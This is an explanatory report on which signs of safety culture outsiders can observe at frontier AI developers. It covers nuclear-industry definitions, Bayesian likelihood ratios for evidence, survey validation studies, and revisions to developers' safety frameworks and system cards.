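# Which signs of safety culture outsiders can observe at AI developers

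## What safety culture is and who is in a position to observe it

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, cost or speed. The term comes from the nuclear industry. Safety researchers have since applied it to airlines, hospitals, oil rigs and, more recently, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of these companies have promised in writing to assess severe risks and to pause if they cannot control them, but they also compete to release the next model first. Safety culture largely determines whether a company keeps such promises when doing so would delay a release. People outside the company have to infer that culture from indirect evidence.

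### The nuclear definition and its neighbours

An expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before anyone had settled its meaning, so the panel defined it in a later report. That report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that safety issues at nuclear plants receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention they deserve. The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), no longer mentions nuclear plants.

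The words about priority matter most here. The panel expected an operator's safety policy to state that safety overrides production and project schedules if necessary. It expected managers to act accordingly, for instance when safety work delays a reactor's restart. The panel considered good procedures insufficient if people followed them mechanically. It also foresaw that everyone in the industry would claim to do all this already, so it added an appendix of questions about tangible evidence. It warned readers to use the questions for self-examination, not as a yes/no checklist.

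Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say at a given moment about how their organisation treats safety, and researchers usually measure it by survey. *Safety Culture*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, draws a similar distinction between an organisation's overall values and behaviour (culture) and how much people think it values safety at one point in time (climate). A survey taken just after layoffs might record a bad climate in a company whose habits have not changed.

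A safety management system consists of plans, risk assessments, audits and training records. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) treats these as a foundation for safety, together with good staff attitudes and senior safety staff who have direct access to the head of the organisation. It says that all of these together still do not amount to a safety culture.

A good safety record does not prove that an organisation has a good safety culture. Weaknesses in culture can build up long before an accident exposes them. The IAEA reviewed nuclear organisations that had seriously declined, and all of them had once ranked among the best performers. The agency's model of decline has five stages: over-confidence that grows out of past success, complacency, denial, danger and collapse. A safety record is an even weaker guide for frontier AI, because developers' safety rules deal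 largely with capabilities and harms that have not yet appeared.

### Schein's three layers

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein gave the standard account of why culture is hard to observe. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) distinguishes three layers of culture by how visible they are.

Artefacts are the surface level of a culture. They include everything a newcomer can see and hear, such as buildings, rituals, organisation charts, published lists of values and the way people behave. Climate is also an artefact. Artefacts are easy to observe but very difficult to interpret. Schein gives the example of Egyptian and Maya pyramids, which look alike, although the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Maya ones were both temples and tombs.

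The next level down is espoused values, the beliefs that members state when asked why they act as they do. These may guide behaviour or only express an aspiration. Hewlett-Packard espoused consensus and teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

The deepest layer consists of underlying assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they rarely discuss them. To use the IAEA's examples, one organisation can simultaneously have a safety policy statement (an artefact), the espoused value that "safety is the top priority", and the underlying assumption that people have to take risks to achieve targets.

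Outsiders mostly see the first two layers, because organisations display them. A developer's published safety rules are an artefact full of espoused values. The third layer, assumptions, is harder to reach even for specialists. Packer (2002), in *A framework for the organizational assumptions underlying safety culture*, found that the nuclear industry's own literature contained plenty of insight into artefacts and espoused values but little understanding of assumptions. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, describes a method for uncovering assumptions in which a consultant asks a group of workers to name some important rules, then asks when it is acceptable to break one of them, and then why. The last answer exposes the assumption. In one New York case, operators working in manholes on hot days left off their safety glasses because the lenses steamed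 up and they could not see their work. The method works only with a group of employees who are willing to talk.

### Indicators

Everyone else has to rely on indicators, which are observable facts used as evidence about safety culture, since nobody can observe it directly. Lagging indicators count past outcomes, such as accidents, while leading indicators measure what an organisation is doing now to prevent them. The IAEA makes nearly the same distinction between "passive" and "positive" indicators. Its examples of positive indicators include the number of audit recommendations that a plant carried out in the past month and the number of safety inspections by senior managers. At an AI developer, the number of harmful incidents after a release would be a lagging indicator, and the share of its testers' recommendations that the company acted on before the release would be a leading one. Incidents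 tend to become public eventually, but the share of recommendations acted on is kept in internal records.

The agency judges that no single indicator is enough and recommends a portfolio. It also considered combining the indicators into one index, but the total may barely move when one component deteriorates if the weights are equal, and may move too much if they are unequal. Measurement also changes behaviour, because managers attend to whatever their superiors count. The strength of a sign as evidence depends partly on how easily a company with a poor culture could produce it.

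### Observer groups and access routes

Two kinds of document and two sets of rules supply much of the evidence about AI developers.

A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and listed risk thresholds, mitigations, pause commitments and governance arrangements among the usual contents.

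A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all reported tests for dangerous capabilities in their model and system cards (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents to the state. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

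Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary general-purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories send their frameworks, and a fuller risk report on each model, to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them.

Information about a developer reaches observers by four routes. The first is publication. Anyone can read the frameworks on the companies' websites, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures changes to such frameworks that the developers did not disclose. The second is confidential filing, which is how the AI Office gets its risk reports. The third is demand or inspection, where the observer takes the initiative, as when the UK government asked several leading AI companies for details of their safety practices and then published them. The fourth is personal testimony. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart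 and colleagues, 2026) cites Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, who testified that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on the mental health of teenage girls. Her testimony concerned a social media product, but Meta also trains large AI models, and information about those could reach observers by the same route.

The observers fall into five groups: the public, regulators, board members, auditors and employees. These groups have different access to information about a developer. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described in detail a position resembling an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for risk. As an example of the differences in access, the table shows what each group could learn about such a position.

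| Observer group | Main access route | What the group could learn about the risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication | That the position exists, and which duties the framework gives it |
| Regulators | Confidential filing; demand or inspection | What the developer files about the role, and its answers to any questions the law lets the regulator ask |
| Board members | Confidential reports from management; demand | What the officer tells the board, and how management answers directors' questions |
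| Auditors | Inspection under contract | What governance records and staff interviews show about the officer's decisions, within the scope of the audit |
| Employees | Their own daily work | Whether colleagues bring problems to the officer, and what happens to them afterwards |

Only employees see the daily work directly. A director may have the right to ask management almost anything, but learns about the company through occasional meetings and papers that management prepares, and has to suspect a problem before asking about it. Directors also get a partial view because they hear mainly from executives. Schein argues that every organisation contains at least three subcultures (executives, engineers and operators) with different assumptions about safety.

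Auditors can get closer than other outsiders, but developers help set the terms. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest could they rule out material deception. The two upper levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

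Outsiders still have some advantages. The IAEA lists symptoms of decline that outsiders notice more easily than staff, who have grown used to them. They include a quality assurance department that nobody respects, standards that have drifted from the rest of the industry's, and a habit of ignoring external reviews. An employee of a large developer may also know one team well but very little about the rest of the company.

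### An early proposal on who should receive what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out what information developers should report and to whom before either set of rules existed. Several of its contributors worked at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. Of the paper's three categories of information, details of development and deployment, such as current and upcoming training runs, would go only to government because they are commercially sensitive. The other two categories, risks and harms and mitigations, would also go to other developers and to independent experts in academia and civil society. A developer would receive other developers' safety information only if it contributed its own.

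Two items in the scheme bear directly on safety culture. The first is near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but did not. The IAEA uses the frequency of near-miss reports as an indicator of how an organisation regards mistakes, so a rising number can be a good sign. The second is organisational risk management. Developers would describe their audits and review processes, including cases where these failed or where the company did not adopt them. Such reports would give outsiders some evidence of how a developer's procedures worked in practice.

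The proposal relies on developers to report, so a company inclined to hide a failed review would also decide whether to report it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the information can also be hard to sort, since a technique for aligning a model can be both a capability, to be shared only with governments, and a mitigation, to be shared more widely. They do not include boards or the general public as recipients, and they mention auditors only as possible partners in government evaluations. SB 53 and the EU Code later divided the information differently.

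### The objection that culture is not a component

Some sociologists doubt that assessing safety culture makes sense. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, found three conceptions of culture in talk about safety: an attitude that causes safe behaviour, something that managers can engineer, and an emergent, indeterminate product of how people in an organisation deal with one another. Silbey defends the third. If culture is both the product and the context of what people do, nobody can isolate it as a cause, adjust it and expect fewer accidents. Silbey adds that people who try to measure culture often focus on the attitudes of the workers with the least authority and overlook conflicts of interest and inequalities of power.

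Kroll and colleagues apply the argument to AI, borrowing Silbey's remark that engineers treat culture like an operating system to install. A culture can make it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, a few engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from prevailing. Appointing an official critic is not enough by itself. In experiments, an assigned devil's advocate has had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as a formality.

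*How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) traces the split between interpretive and functionalist views of safety culture to a first wave of debate that ran from around 1990 to the mid-2000s. Practitioners have continued to measure safety culture. For example, the IAEA offers organisations a model for setting goals and measuring progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*.

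The objection does rule out treating a survey score, an index or a count of policies as a direct measure of safety culture. It is a much weaker objection to using indicators as evidence. The IAEA concedes that any measurement of safety culture must be indirect, and the critics also reason from observable facts. Kroll and colleagues illustrate a culture that rejects bad news with Silicon Valley Bank, which ran a stress test, found its bond portfolio vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. That response is an indicator in the sense defined above, and a telling one, because it shows what the bank did when a warning conflicted with growth.

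Their criticism also suggests better evidence than staff attitudes. They argue that a critic inside a company may provide only the appearance of scrutiny unless the critic has independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Each of these is a question of fact that some observer can investigate. The public can read a company's framework to find out whether a safety team has the power to stop a release. Only internal records and staff can show whether the team has ever used that power and what happened to its members afterwards.

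## When a visible sign counts as evidence about safety culture

A sign of safety culture can be visible to everyone and still be weak evidence. For example, a company that never intends to let its safety team stop a release can still write in its framework that the team may do so. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the sign appears at companies with a strong safety culture compared with companies with a weak one. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, so the existence of one is now hardly evidence about culture, though its contents may still be.

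### The likelihood ratio

The standard measure of how far a sign should change an observer's mind is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | weak culture) ÷ P(sign | strong culture)

A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of weak-culture companies that show it divided by the share of strong-culture companies that show it. A ratio of 1 means the sign is worthless as evidence. A ratio above 1 points towards a weak culture, and a ratio below 1 points towards a strong one.

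The observer also needs a starting estimate, called a prior. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's safety culture is weak, the prior odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The table applies the rule to three signs. All its figures are invented, including the prior.

| Sign (invented figures) | Share of weak cultures showing it | Share of strong cultures showing it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a weak culture if the sign is present | Chance if it is absent |
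|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some staff complain anonymously online | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 31% | 22% |
| A senior safety researcher resigns | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% | 20% |
| The company releases a model before finishing a test that its own rules require | 50% | 10% | 5 | 68% | 19% |

The skipped test raises the odds of a weak culture from 0.43 to 2.14, or a probability of 2.14 ÷ 3.14 = 68%. Online complaints are the most common of the three signs, but they move the estimate by only one percentage point, because 90% of companies with a weak culture have them and so does nearly the same share of other companies. The absence of complaints would be more informative than their presence, but on these figures only about one company in seven has none.

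Sorting companies into weak and strong safety cultures is a simplification, since culture comes in degrees and varies between teams. The same reasoning works with more than two categories, but the observer then has to estimate more numbers.

### Several signs from one document

An observer who finds two signs can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent both among companies with a weak culture and among companies with a strong one. Within each group, the second sign must be equally common in companies with and without the first. Signs from a single document rarely meet this condition.

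Suppose a system card omits both the names of the outside testers and their objections, and each omission has a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 4, which raises the estimate from 30% to 63%. But if cards that lack the names always lack the objections too, perhaps because someone cut the whole passage on outside testing to save space, the second omission adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at the 46% that the first omission alone gives. Most real cases lie somewhere between. The correct multiplier for the second sign is its ratio among companies that show the first. If 90% of the weak companies and 80% of the strong companies with the first omission also have the second, the multiplier is 1.125, and the estimate rises from 46% to only 49%.

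The error from treating related omissions as independent grows quickly with the length of the checklist. Ten independent omissions, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 1,024 and raise the probability of a weak culture to 99.8%. If all ten result from one editorial decision, the correct probability is still 46%.

Reader and Gillespie (2022) found this kind of dependence in *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture*, which assessed 312 large European companies. They used 83 indicators from seven sources, including earnings calls, employees' online reviews and data on executives, to measure eight dimensions of culture such as integrity and governance. The indicators clustered by source, although those for the same dimension, such as integrity, should have agreed wherever they came from, and the researchers could not establish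 a coherent set of reliable dimensions. They think this probably happened because each source reflects the values and practices of a different group, such as managers or employees.

An observer therefore usually learns more from a second source than from another item in the same source. But separate sources may share an origin, as when a news article and several anonymous reviews all repeat the same rumour.

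### What makes a sign weaker

Some signs of safety culture are easy to fake, such as a statement that safety comes first. Expensive signs are not always better evidence. In the theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, a signal separates good from bad only if it is a greater burden for the bad ones. A large donation to safety research is expensive, but no more so for a careless company than for a careful one. Delaying a profitable release to finish a safety test is better evidence, because a company that gives safety little weight has less reason to accept the loss. Outsiders still have to know why the release was late, since a company can claim it delayed for safety when the product was unfinished.

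Documents that companies write about themselves are especially prone to this problem. Reader, Gillespie and colleagues (2020) warn in *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* that impression management strongly influences annual reports, because companies write them for investors. *Extracting organizational culture from text* (2024) introduces a tool that measures culture by counting words and phrases. It treats companies' marketing texts as evidence of how they want to be seen, not of the culture itself.

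A company can also mislead without faking anything, by choosing what to show. Suppose that an outside audit would give a good result at 90% of companies with a strong culture and 40% of those with a weak one. If every company has to publish its only audit, a good result has a ratio of 0.44 and lowers the estimated probability of a weak culture from 30% to 16%. If each company instead commissions five independent audits and publishes the best, about 92% of those with a weak culture and practically all of those with a strong one will have a good result to show. The ratio rises to 0.92, and the estimate falls only to 28%. The published audit could be identical in both cases, so to interpret it, a reader has to know how many audits there were and who decided to publish this one. This is why it matters that, as Brundage and colleagues found, developers can influence the scope and publication of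 their assessments.

*I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports surveys at organisations that ran reactors, processed nuclear materials or cleaned up contaminated sites. With rare exceptions, managers viewed safety culture more positively than the people who did the work. Most of what a company publishes passes through managers, so the selection may be too favourable even when they are honest.

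Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. At the American bank Wells Fargo, the number of accounts sold may once have been a fair sign of how well branches served customers. Managers then set aggressive sales targets, and by 2016 it had emerged that employees had opened two million fake accounts. Safety figures can become unreliable in the same way. A bonus for an injury-free month, for example, rewards employees for not reporting injuries as well as for avoiding them. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit which suggested that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons that include fear of discipline and of losing incentives.

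For AI developers, this means a likelihood ratio can go out of date. If public scorecards start awarding points for a whistleblowing policy, companies that had no interest in one will adopt it. The policy may do some good, but having one will be weaker evidence of a strong safety culture than it was before.

Silence is the hardest sign to interpret. Beus and colleagues point out that a workplace without injuries may be safe, or may simply not have had enough time for an injury to occur. Injuries may also have gone unreported. In the table above, an observer certain that the company had skipped no required test would lower the estimate to 19%. Outsiders seldom know this. If they hear of only one skipped test in five, they hear of none at 90% of weak companies and 98% of strong ones, and silence lowers the estimate only to 28%. Silence is even less informative if weak companies are better at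 keeping secrets. If outsiders hear of one case in ten at weak companies but one in two at strong ones, both groups have a publicly known case 5% of the time, so neither a report nor its absence helps distinguish weak companies from strong ones.

Economists who study disclosure argue that silence should count against a company when disclosure is free and credible and everyone knows the company has the information. Under those conditions, the company with the best results will publish them. The next best then has to publish too, to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on until only the worst stay silent. AI developers seldom face all of these conditions. They can cite trade secrets or security, and outsiders may not know whether a given test ever took place. A legal duty to report removes some of these excuses, so silence about a required disclosure is stronger evidence than silence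 about an optional one.

### Staff surveys and safety records in other industries

To find real ratios, researchers would need to measure culture at many organisations and compare it with what happens there. They have come closest by comparing survey scores with safety records.

The US nuclear industry suits this work unusually well because it has dozens of similar sites and detailed records. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) uses a survey sent in summer 2010 to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. The response rate was 48%, which left 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country. Respondents rated 110 statements on a seven-point scale, for example that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals, and the researchers kept 60 of these for the main analysis. Morrow and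 colleagues call the result a measure of safety culture, although in the terms used here it measures safety climate. They correlated each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in the same year and the next, seven of which are in the table. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems.

| Performance measure | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
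|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings traced to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Allegations reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Industrial accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

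The significant correlations for the overall score ran from −0.26 to −0.45, so the survey accounted for roughly 7 to 20% of the variation between sites. If scores and shutdown rates both followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.37 would put about 62% of the sites with the worse shutdown records in the lower half of survey scores, against 38% of the sites with the better records. A low score would then have a modest likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and the strongest correlation in the table would give about 1.8. These ratios are for poor performance, which also depends on equipment and luck, so a low score may be better evidence about the culture itself. Still, a large survey inside nearly every plant in the country gave weaker evidence than the resignation in the invented example.

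Accident rates were the only measure with no significant correlation in either year, though they are the obvious one for an outsider to check. Accidents at these sites are rare, and a count of injured workers leaves out near misses and minor events. Sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude around them tended to have more allegations in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees who go to the regulator may have lost confidence in their company's handling of problems. Frequent reports to people outside the company can therefore be a bad sign, even though frequent internal reports of near misses can be a good one.

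Staff in the survey agreed almost unanimously that they were personally responsible for safety, with an average score of 6.54 out of 7, so their answers did little to distinguish good sites from bad. Scores for management commitment and for decision-making had a correlation of 0.93, so treating them as separate evidence comes close to counting the same evidence twice.

It is less certain whether surveys can predict later problems as well as reflect current ones. The overall score correlated significantly with six of the eleven measures in the same year and seven in the next. But when Morrow and colleagues analyzed the survey's nine themes together, the themes significantly explained five measures in the same year and only two a year later. They caution that a single survey cannot show cause, and that nobody has established a score above which a safety culture counts as healthy.

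Studies in other industries have found relationships of about the same size. Beus and colleagues pooled studies of safety climate and injuries, and separated those that surveyed climate before the injuries from those that surveyed it afterwards, a distinction that many earlier researchers had blurred. The average correlation between a group's climate and its injuries was −0.24 when the survey came first and −0.29 when the injuries came first, so a poor survey result may partly be a reaction to a recent accident. The range of plausible values for the correlation with later injuries included zero, and the correlation was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Employees' perception of management's commitment to safety, which had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, was the only survey theme for which the range excluded zero. This theme is also the closest to the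 definition of safety culture as a matter of priority.

Pooled studies report much stronger links, between 0.43 and 0.61, when they use employees' descriptions of their own safe behaviour instead of accident counts. Part of the difference may arise because the same people answer both sets of questions, which is the same problem as relying on a single document.

It is also hard to guess in advance which questions will be informative. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) matched a survey of 7,728 employees with incident records at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. One question asked whether operators had the power to shut equipment down when safety devices failed, much like an AI safety team's power to stop a model release. The answers were almost unrelated to environmental incidents such as spills, with correlations between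 −0.06 and 0.06. But sites whose employees said they did a good job of routine housekeeping tended to have fewer of the more serious spills and releases the following year, with a correlation of −0.42.

That result deserves some caution because Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations for environmental incidents and only seven were significant, when chance alone would produce about five. All seven were in the expected direction and involved just three questions, so they are probably not all due to chance. The worst category of incident, which outsiders care about most, was too rare to analyse.

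Even a well-designed survey reflects only the views of those who answer it. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reports response rates of 30% and then 37% for two surveys at the US aviation regulator's safety office, compared with 70% or more at the nuclear regulator. It describes surveys as useful mainly for starting conversations inside the organisation, which an outsider who receives only the average score doesn't hear.

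### Signs gathered without asking the organisation

Few outsiders can survey a company's staff, so researchers have looked for "unobtrusive indicators", measures of culture that do not require engaging with employees. Reader and colleagues searched the literature up to 2017 and found 35 articles with 135 such indicators, drawn from sources like annual reports, staff emails, online reviews and executive pay. They first asked whether each indicator could reflect values shared by a group in the organisation. About 40% could not. Lawsuits, for example, may reveal more about the people who sue than about the company. For the rest, they looked for evidence that the measurement was sound and that it was related to an independent outcome. Only 12 of the 135 indicators (9%) had both.

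Indicators based on text written by many people did best in this review. Those based on company practices, such as policies and reward systems, were generally less well established, because it was often unclear whose values they represented. This is a problem for anyone studying AI developers, since published policies are among the easiest things to find. But the review covered organisational culture in general, and an indicator that fails for teamwork might still work for safety.

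Later work has not settled the matter. Reader and Gillespie's 83 indicators distinguished between companies and between industries, but only one of the eight dimensions, customer focus, was associated with the financial return they used as an outcome. *Extracting organizational culture from text* reports that the dimensions of culture found in text closely resemble those found in surveys, though how closely depends on the type of text. This is encouraging, but it concerns how the dimensions relate to one another and does not establish that a company that uses careful language also behaves carefully.

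The most promising results come from anonymous staff reviews. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, used Glassdoor reviews to predict corporate violations. They built an index from words that were more common in reviews of companies that later committed violations than in those of similar companies that did not. They then tested the index on data they had not used to build it. It improved predictions even after they accounted for company size, performance, press coverage, industry risk and earlier violations. The index was most useful for predicting longer-term risk at companies with little history of misconduct, where outsiders have the least other evidence. It also rose before employees filed whistleblower complaints.

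Employee reviews can signal misconduct even when the reviewers know of no crime, because they describe sales pressure, promotions and the behaviour of superiors, and these conditions can precede misconduct. Some reviewers do seem to know more. According to *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, employees' overall ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations while financial misconduct was under way. The drop was concentrated among older staff, staff in the company's headquarters state, and staff more likely to be managers. Managers may be too positive in general, but a sudden fall in their ratings could still be an early warning.

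Glassdoor and the *MIT Sloan Management Review* ran a joint project to measure corporate culture. MIT SMR/Glassdoor (2019) found that, in the years before the Wells Fargo scandal, the bank's reviewers mentioned integrity almost twice as often as reviewers from other large banks, but were only half as likely to say anything good about their employer's ethics. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers already knew which bank had failed. A likelihood ratio also requires an estimate of how often a bank without a scandal would stand out as much on one of the project's more than 90 topics. Campbell and Shang's test on fresh data is better evidence because it also counts false alarms.

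Reader and colleagues warn that online reviews may over-represent disgruntled employees and are open to manipulation. General misconduct also differs from neglect of severe risks, since a company could keep honest accounts, treat its staff well and still release a dangerous model.

### Why validation is harder for AI developers

There are too few frontier developers for anyone to repeat the nuclear study on them. Stelling and colleagues had twelve frameworks to score, compared with 63 nuclear sites and 312 European companies. With twelve companies, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach statistical significance only about 15% of the time. Detecting it in four studies out of five would take about 85 companies. An observed correlation of 0.3 among twelve companies would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.33 to 0.75. Morrow and colleagues mention an earlier study of 13 offshore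 oil and gas installations that had this problem. Its correlations had the expected sign but were not statistically significant. Campbell and Shang learned a vocabulary of warning words from a much larger set of companies, and a dozen would be far too few for that.

Researchers also have few outcomes to correlate the signs with. An unplanned reactor shutdown means much the same at every plant, and an industry body and a regulator both count them. Incidents are harder to compare across AI developers, because their products, users and monitoring systems differ, and a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. The catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent are even rarer than the serious chemical incidents that Payne and colleagues had to leave out. Less serious events could stand in for them, as they do in the nuclear industry, but researchers would first have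 to show that the two are related.

Signs are also hard to test because AI developers change quickly. The studies of later injuries that Beus and colleagues pooled followed groups for about nine months on average, and prediction was weaker in the longer studies. A frontier developer may release several models and hire a large part of its staff in that time. By the time there were enough outcomes to test a sign, the company would have changed, and new disclosure laws might have led every developer to show it.

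Comparisons within a company could help. Payne and colleagues studied sites of a single manufacturer, so all the sites had the same top management and the same definitions of an incident. A developer could likewise compare its teams, or successive releases, and check whether the teams that reported more pressure also skipped more tests. The data are internal, so only the company or an auditor with deep access could do this.

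Other outsiders have to estimate the ratios by judgement, and they can show their uncertainty with ranges. If an observer believes that a safety researcher's resignation has a ratio between 1 and 3, a 30% prior rises to between 30 and 56%. For a sentence in a mission statement, the plausible range might be 0.9 to 1.2, which gives 28 to 34%. The observer can narrow the range for the resignation by finding out why the researcher left, but would gain little from reading the mission statement more closely.

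## What developers' own publications show the public

Most of what the public knows about safety at AI developers comes from documents the developers write. Readers learn more from a document when they can compare it with something else, such as an earlier version, the date of a release or the company's later conduct.

### Safety frameworks and their revisions

Anyone can read a developer's safety framework to see what it commits to, who has the final say on a release, and how often it uses "may" instead of "will". But a company with a weak safety culture could publish the same text. Revisions tend to be better evidence. A developer may rewrite a promise because it was badly designed or because keeping it has become burdensome, and the timing and stated reasons sometimes help readers tell which. Readers need their own copies of old versions because developers do not announce every change,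 as *Silent Revision* documents.

The table shows four revisions from 2025 and 2026. Red teams are experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and a state-compromised insider is an employee whom a government has recruited or coerced.

| Revision | Earlier text | Later text | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A security standard excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders from the threats it had to stop | It excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Anthropic called the revision minor |
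| xAI, August 2025 | Outside red teams would test safeguards | xAI "may" give red teams unredacted versions of its publications | No clear reason |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Three named internal councils had a role in oversight | An "appropriate governance function" has it | No clear reason |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready | No promise to pause regardless of competitors | Competition and a lack of regulation |

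Stelling and colleagues, who tracked the xAI and Google DeepMind changes, point out that a company can simplify its public text while it strengthens its internal practice. The timing of some revisions makes them look worse. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. A careful company might also drop a badly chosen threshold, but it would have an obvious reason to explain why.

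Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that had to meet that standard. Outsiders cannot tell from the published text whether the company weakened the standard to keep its release date or whether staff noticed an unrealistic requirement only when they had to meet it.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's promise to pause. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer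 bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still choose to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can.

A company that cites competition as a reason for withdrawing a safety commitment appears to give safety a lower priority, but one that cared less could have kept the promise on its website and ignored it. Anthropic explained its rewrite at length, arguing in part that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a finding of danger forces a halt, staff have a reason not to make the finding. The new version also introduced regular risk reports. Two months later, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, request external reviews of them.

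The change does little to distinguish Anthropic from its main rivals. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

Withdrawing a safety pledge lowers the value of the developer's next one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. A company risks little by making a promise it can withdraw alone. Readers should therefore check whether anyone else has to consent to a change, and what the company would lose by making that change.

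Good record-keeping at least makes such changes visible. On a public page, Anthropic (2026) lists dated versions of its policy and describes what changed in each. It had published nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. The page links to marked-up comparisons for four versions but not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, so a reader who wants to trace the pause commitment has to compare two long documents.

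### When a system card appears and what it leaves out

The simplest check on a system card, also called a model card, is to compare its date with the day the public could first use the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. It published one in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

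Google's explanation is coherent, but the company decides which models to call experimental. People can misuse a model under either label, so it is fairer to measure any delay from the date of first public access. A delay of a few weeks might come from a weak safety culture or from slow editing. It is stronger evidence of a weak culture if it recurs or breaks a promise the company made. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so a missing report should be rarer, and stronger evidence, than it was in 2025.

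Checking whether the published test results are complete takes longer. A reader can list the risks a company classes as severe in its framework and look for a test result on each. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no xAI data on whether its model could carry out AI research, and no manipulation tests from Meta. They also found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help than without it.

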